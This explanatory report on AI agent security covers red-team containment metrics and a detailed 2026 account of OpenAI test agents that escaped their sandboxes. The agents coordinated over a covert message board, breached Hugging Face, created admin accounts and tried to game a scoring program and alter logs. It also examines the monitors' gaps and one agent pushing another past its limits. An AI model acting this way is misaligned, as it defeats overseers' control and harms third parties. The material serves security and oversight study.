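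NVIDIA's red team found similar weaknesses in several agents over six months. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* names missing access control as the most common failure. Some agents held one employee's credentials but took requests from anyone authorised on the internal network. In the accounts office, that would let any colleague who could message the assistant use the clerk's bank access. The other recurring failures were tools that could run arbitrary code, unrestricted network connections, and passwords stored where the agent could read them.

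In a simple version of this test, a script can take the model's place and propose harmful calls directly, such as a payment to an unregistered account, while the operator checks that the program refuses them. The script could try all 15,625 possible sequences of six calls to the assistant's five tools in a little over four hours, at one second per sequence. The operator would have to repeat the dangerous sequences with different files, addresses and amounts.

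### Measuring containment

For a containment test, the red team needs sessions in which the agent has already started to do harm, with the detector running and the usual staff on duty. The operator should report four measures:

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate per session | The share of harmful sessions that raise an alarm | An alarm after the last payment counts as a success |
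| Time to containment | The time from the first harmful or forbidden action to the moment the session can do no more | An average may leave out sessions that nobody stopped |
| Harm before containment | The money, data or files lost in that time | The total depends on what the fake environment contains |
| Harmless sessions stopped | The share of ordinary sessions that the system pauses or ends | The test work may be simpler than real work |

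The clock should stop when the session's last effect occurs. Khan found that some agent frameworks let actions finish after reporting a cancellation, so the operator should check the bank's ledger for payments instead of relying on a message that the session has ended.

Suppose the red team runs 100 harmful sessions, each of which makes a fraudulent payment of $2,000 at once and another every minute. Left alone, a session ends after 30 minutes. The results might be:

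| Sessions | Time to containment | Payments per session | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 seconds | 1 | $160,000 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 10 | $200,000 |
| 10 | Never contained | 30 | $600,000 |

The ten sessions that nobody contained account for 62.5% of the loss, which the company's 90% detection rate and 10-second median time to containment do not reflect. Even the fastest response comes after one payment, so a lower limit on each payment would help more than a faster detector.

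Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis in a company red-team exercise that measured only detection. Within an authorised sandbox, the red team planted hostile material in a source that the company's vulnerability-finding agent read. The material made the agent write its report before verifying its findings, or run a script where it should have followed an ordinary link. TraceAegis caught 132 altered sequences. Liu and colleagues also found 14 hostile instructions among 1,087 tool responses, but don't say how many the red team had planted. They report no time to containment, and nobody tested whether an alarm would have stopped the agent before it ran the script.

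Other published campaigns provide even less information about containment. CAISI's evaluations, Red Hat's trial and the two competitions all measured whether attacks succeeded. When OpenAI reran its long-running model, it tested a monitor that pauses sessions but published no times. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success rates grow with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one type of tool, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

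Companies may not have these figures for their own systems either. IT Brew reports that in a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, nine in ten IT leaders said they could find a rogue agent, but only 26% thought they could measure its impact within minutes.

In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate agents. The practices recommend drills, severity scores and mechanisms that can rapidly block or end an agent's activity, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that companies should confirm containment before agents resume work. CAISI, since renamed, developed the practices with the other agencies.

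The practices define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without anyone instructing it. An action caused by an attacker's injection counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. A company that based its drills on this definition alone would practise for an agent that misbehaves by itself, but not for one that follows an attacker's instructions in an invoice. The steps for stopping the agent are much the same in both cases, but after an injection somebody also has to find the hostile text and keep it out of other sessions.

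### What a clean result proves

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If all n attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/n. The success rate could therefore still be almost 1 in 100, which is high enough for an attacker who can send a few hundred invoices.

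Willison (2026) discusses a public test in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 0.05%. Willison thinks such results show that training has made injection much harder, but he still wouldn't deploy an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

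He objects that the bound doesn't cover attacks nobody tried. If the red team sent 300 hostile invoices in English, the result isn't reliable evidence of how the assistant would handle hostile invoices in Polish or false notes in its memory.

Attempts are often less independent than they look. Suppose the 300 invoices are 30 slightly different versions of each of ten texts, and all versions of a text succeed or fail together. The red team has then effectively made ten attempts, and the upper bound is 26%. The TraceAegis exercise has a similar weakness. If its cases were independent, 132 detections in 140 would imply a true detection rate between about 89% and 97%. But all 140 cases came from two kinds of change, so the range is weak evidence of how often a third kind would be detected.

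A small red team may find nothing because nobody on it had the right idea. In the 2026 competition, one of the 464 participants submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that had hired ten of the participants at random would have had about a 2% chance of including that person. Others might have found the method with more time, and professional testers aren't a random sample.

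### Combining the layers

Suppose 5% of attacks get past the limits and containment fails in 20% of tests. Multiplying the two gives 1%, which looks like the share of attacks that do lasting harm. This is correct only if the failures are independent. In general:

P(breach and containment failure) = P(breach) × P(containment failure, given a breach)

The attacks that get past the limits are not a random selection. They are often subtle ones, which a detector is also more likely to miss. Suppose a company tests 1,000 attacks, of which 800 are crude and 200 are subtle. It measures containment separately, by making the agent carry out every one of them:

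| Type of attack | Attacks | Get past the limits | Containment failure rate | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 800 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Subtle | 200 | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 20% | 25 (2.5%) |

The two overall rates are still 5% and 20%, but containment fails in half of the real breaches, so 25 attacks in 1,000 do lasting harm instead of ten. If it failed in all of them, the combined rate would be 5%, and containment would prevent no lasting harm.

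The company can avoid the mistake by testing containment on attacks that have got past the limits, but it will have few of them. If containment fails in half of 50 breaches, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The assumed-compromise test supplies many more cases, but the company then has to give the subtle attacks more weight.

Layers are most likely to fail together if they share a weakness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks often worked on several models, especially models from the same developer, and warned of correlated failures. If the accounts office used one model as the assistant and a closely related model to judge its tool calls, text that fooled one might also fool the other, but a rule that compares account numbers doesn't share this weakness.

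A red team can look for shared weaknesses by recording which layer stopped each attack and studying the attacks that no layer stopped. In Red Hat's trial, these attacks included the false memories. Another filter of the same type would probably have let them through too, but a check on where each memory came from might have caught some.

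## What did alarms and containment do in the incidents of 2026?

Red-team campaigns rarely measure containment, so the fullest record of what happens after an alarm comes from an accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives dates, and often exact times, for the warnings and the responses.

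The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that downloaded software packages from the internet. The agents used this service first to exchange messages and then to get out of the sandboxes.

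### The warnings

OpenAI says it first contained the intrusion on 20 July. The table's last column shows the number of days from each warning to that date.

| Date | Warning | Response | Days to 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The significance doesn't reach the leaders who handle the July outage | 55 |
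| 27 June | A security tool detects a port sweep, a scan for services to connect to | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | An alert follows the collapse of the package service | Responders take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials; evaluations resume on 7 July | 15 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken in | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | 4 |
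| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual use of identities linked to the package service | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs the same day | 1 |

The intrusion itself, from 11 to 13 July, isn't in the table because OpenAI didn't notice it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company learned of it about a week later. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one server process to administrator-level access across several computer clusters in under 13 hours, so even responding to an alarm the next morning could have been too late.

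Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Forlini reports their finding that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents could already produce the answers, but they worked on the assumption that the test's scoring program might reject them as cheating. They spent nearly all of their effort trying to get the program to accept the answers as legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. But OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how an agent had found its answer, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the attack gained them nothing.

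### Why the early warnings didn't stop the agents

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. A better detector would fix only some of these failures, because missing a sign is different from failing to act on it.

On 27 June the tool raised a correct alarm, and the staff who investigated found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. The staff misjudged what this meant, perhaps because an agent scanning a network during a test of hacking skills can look like an agent doing its job. In the cost rule for alarms, p was close to 1 because the staff had confirmed the activity. Their mistake was in estimating H, the harm that the agents could still do.

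Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion. The response on 5 July was much stronger, since OpenAI took the whole service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw the agents had used to gain administrator rights. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The message board returned later that day in a new form.

Part of the problem remained in the model, because rebuilding a server removes an agent's messages and stolen credentials but not what the model has learned to try. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board and the first route to the internet existed. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs. To prevent the intrusion, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the evaluations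 off until it understood why the agents were writing to each other.

No one had escalated the observation from late May to the right people. If the leaders who dealt with the outage had understood it, they would have known that agents had been getting onto the internet for almost six weeks. Without it, they could reasonably treat the outage as the compromise of one service and repair that service.

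OpenAI's report is less clear about whether anybody lacked the authority to stop the run. It says only that on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, not who could have overruled them. But in its plan of action, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their return, so this was probably unclear in July.

Detection failed from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the company doesn't intend, but they weren't active in these evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on coding agents that employees used. That left detection to conventional security tools, which look for unusual network traffic and account use.

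The alert on 19 July was partly luck, because it came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not from the Hugging Face intrusion. Without that attack, OpenAI might have first learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's package service in their evidence.

### From the alert to the last shutdown

The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. They also took control of a host computer outside their container and created a new administrator account. A monitor that depends on credentials an agent can access is a poor reference monitor, because the agent may be able to tamper with it.

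The best starting point for measuring time to containment in the intrusion is 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when an agent first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server. Responders began stopping runs about eight and a half days later. The intrusion had already ended on 13 July, so containment did not shorten it.

Responders also had to do more than stop the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six groups of containers that agents had started, and disabled 311 package repositories that served as message boards. The account from the previous afternoon lasted until 00:55, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs. Until then, anyone who obtained its password could have used it, whether or not the agent that created it was still running.

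OpenAI then cut all outbound network access from the research sandboxes. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family, but they later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. This is a larger case of the missing-records problem described in the section on containment, because a company can't stop every copy of a model until it knows where they all are.

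OpenAI paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code, and acknowledged great cost and delay to its research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company lost two weeks of one kind of training and kept its largest planned run on hold. Stopping on 27 June would have immediately interrupted only a single evaluation run.

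### Would the safeguards in OpenAI's products have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected that the incident was unsafe. Its evidence comes from its own tests, which measure different things.

OpenAI says that the classifiers its products use to block dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym. The classifiers would presumably also have flagged an agent that stayed in its sandbox and solved the task as intended, because the task is to write a working exploit. The result is therefore good evidence that a customer couldn't easily have set up such a job, but not that the classifiers can recognise an escape.

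Another test measured how often the model tried to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI ran the model with the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding agent. Even after such a reduction, the few remaining agents could help others attack by sharing what they found. In this incident, one agent discovered 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. If 700 agents would otherwise have joined the attack, a reduction to 1% would still leave seven.

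The most relevant test used Codex's auto-review mode, in which a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. OpenAI applied it to recordings of the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested. Since auto-review can block a call, it could have contained some of the harm. But OpenAI doesn't say how many recordings it used or how many harmless calls the reviewer would have flagged, so readers can't calculate its precision.

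OpenAI also says that the monitors it built afterwards, when run on a replay of the agents' recorded behaviour, alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and over 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes an alert that early would have given its staff time to intervene before the models could access external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

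That margin depends on which escape it is measured from. OpenAI's own timeline puts agents on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's server disclosed its secrets. An alert half an hour after that escape would still have come about 76 hours before the disclosure. The replay's margin therefore seems to be measured from a later escape, probably the one on the night of 9 July, when agents had already been using external services for a day or more.

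The replay was also an easy test. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve how its monitoring detects the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. If the monitors in the replay included those improvements, they were tested on the same incident that had been used to improve them. Testing how well they handle something new would require a different incident.

No outsider has published a check of these claims, as Diario TI notes for the replay. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI confirm key findings about the incident, but this was not a test of the monitors. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days spent at OpenAI trying to understand how the models behaved. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the observation in May and the response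 after 19 July.

A legal duty to report may not help either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. The research model behind most of this incident was never put on the market.

Even a perfect replay would test only whether the alarm goes off, not how people respond to it. On 27 June, 14 days before the breach, an alarm went off, and the people who handled it let the run continue.

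### The new monitoring system

OpenAI described its expanded monitoring in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October. Like Google's commercial detector, it spends little computing power on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, pick out suspicious activity. OpenAI sets them to miss as little as possible, at the price of more false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of what they don't flag.
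2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its tool calls.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history of a suspicious case, and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

The random sample is a sensible precaution because the probes may not detect new kinds of misbehaviour. A single harmful episode that the probes miss has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewing model. If the probes miss 20 independent episodes of the same kind, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewing model is 64%. Random sampling can therefore help find recurring misbehaviour, but it would probably miss a single fraudulent payment.

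NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that training runs of the most capable models, and employees' use of Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. That model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space in its context. A turn can be long because it includes everything the agent does before handing back control. OpenAI was still working towards checking at least every 30 minutes.

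The monitors also depend on models writing down what they are doing. In the July incident, some agents tried to erase or alter records of their own actions to deceive the test's scoring program, and they described the plan openly in their reasoning. None of the attempts that OpenAI found changed the logs its monitors read. A model that stopped stating such plans would be harder to catch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now measures how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

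Operators could raise the share of alarms that are correct by watching long sessions on apparently impossible tasks more closely, because misbehaviour is more common in them. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason.

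### Which promises had OpenAI kept by December?

The August report contains a long plan of action, much of it in the future tense. The table lists the parts about alarms and containment.

| Promise in August | Last reported state |
|---|---|
| Notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding concerning activity | In use for every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra; checks every 30 minutes not yet guaranteed |
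| End an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert | In development in August; unclear whether it was in use by December |
| Find and stop evaluations across the company by model or task | In development in August; unclear whether it was in use by December |
| Close indirect routes to the internet | OpenAI says it now cuts whole clusters off, and considers it responsible to train its most capable models without live internet access |
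| Test the defences continually with AI attackers | In use by November, with OpenAI's strongest models trying to get out |
| Define who escalates a warning and who decides | Planned in August; no outside evidence that it works |

Automatic shutdown matters most when an alert arrives at night or staff misinterpret it. At the end of October, the process still depended on people. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that alerts human responders, who investigate and take action. Under the August rule described earlier, they might take up to an hour to pause a run. An hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the 13-hour takeover of Hugging Face's clusters, but it is far too slow for an agent that can send money.

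The changes in training may do more than any of these to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company now tracks throughout training how often its monitors flag a model, and uses this rate to help decide whether to continue a run. Tracking it should reveal a rise in rule-breaking like the one during the research model's training, which OpenAI found only afterwards.

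Independent checks had begun but had not yet produced results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November. METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring, and Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developers.

### A faster response in September

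On 20 September, a model in a training run reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. It got out through a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The new monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

This is a great improvement on July, and it is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. However, the 18 minutes cover only the time until somebody started to review the alert, and containment took longer. Unlike in June, OpenAI then paused this type of training for its most capable models while it strengthened the safeguards. It resumed after 11 days, on 1 October.

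The incident also came after OpenAI had announced stricter network isolation. The egress control failed again by a different route, and the monitoring limited the consequences. A company that had relied on the repaired sandbox alone might not have known about the escape for days. But one success doesn't establish a detection rate, because nobody can count the escapes the monitors missed.

Judging by published accounts, no alarm appears to have started Anthropic's investigation. Axios reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the affected evaluations back to April, so some of the activity may have gone unrecognised for about three months. The careful limits that Anthropic's engineers had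 by then built into its products, described earlier, don't protect a badly configured test.

Other incidents remain poorly documented. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the July intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that figure. If it is roughly right, the cases with a public timeline are a small sample, and probably include those hardest to overlook.

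### Instructions from other agents

In all of these incidents, the agents were trying to complete tasks set by their own developers, not responding to a hostile prompt from outside. In the Hugging Face case, they lacked the safeguards that customers' agents have. Their activity was also conspicuous, with port sweeps, new administrator accounts and an outage. A hijacked accounts-payable assistant might make only one payment to the wrong account, using the usual tools in the usual order. The delays of July and the 15 minutes of September are therefore poor guides to how soon an operator would notice such an attack.

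The message board produced something close to an indirect prompt injection. OpenAI describes an agent that was planning to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after recognising that its task didn't permit this. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead and giving it a six-minute deadline. Agents often trusted goals they received this way, although nobody had authorised the channel.

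A filter on web pages and emails would have missed these messages, because they were stored on OpenAI's own package service. OpenAI now plans to train its models to resist manipulation through unverified channels. An agent's developer can also apply the rule for untrusted content to messages from other agents, so that a session that has read one can no longer take consequential actions without a check.
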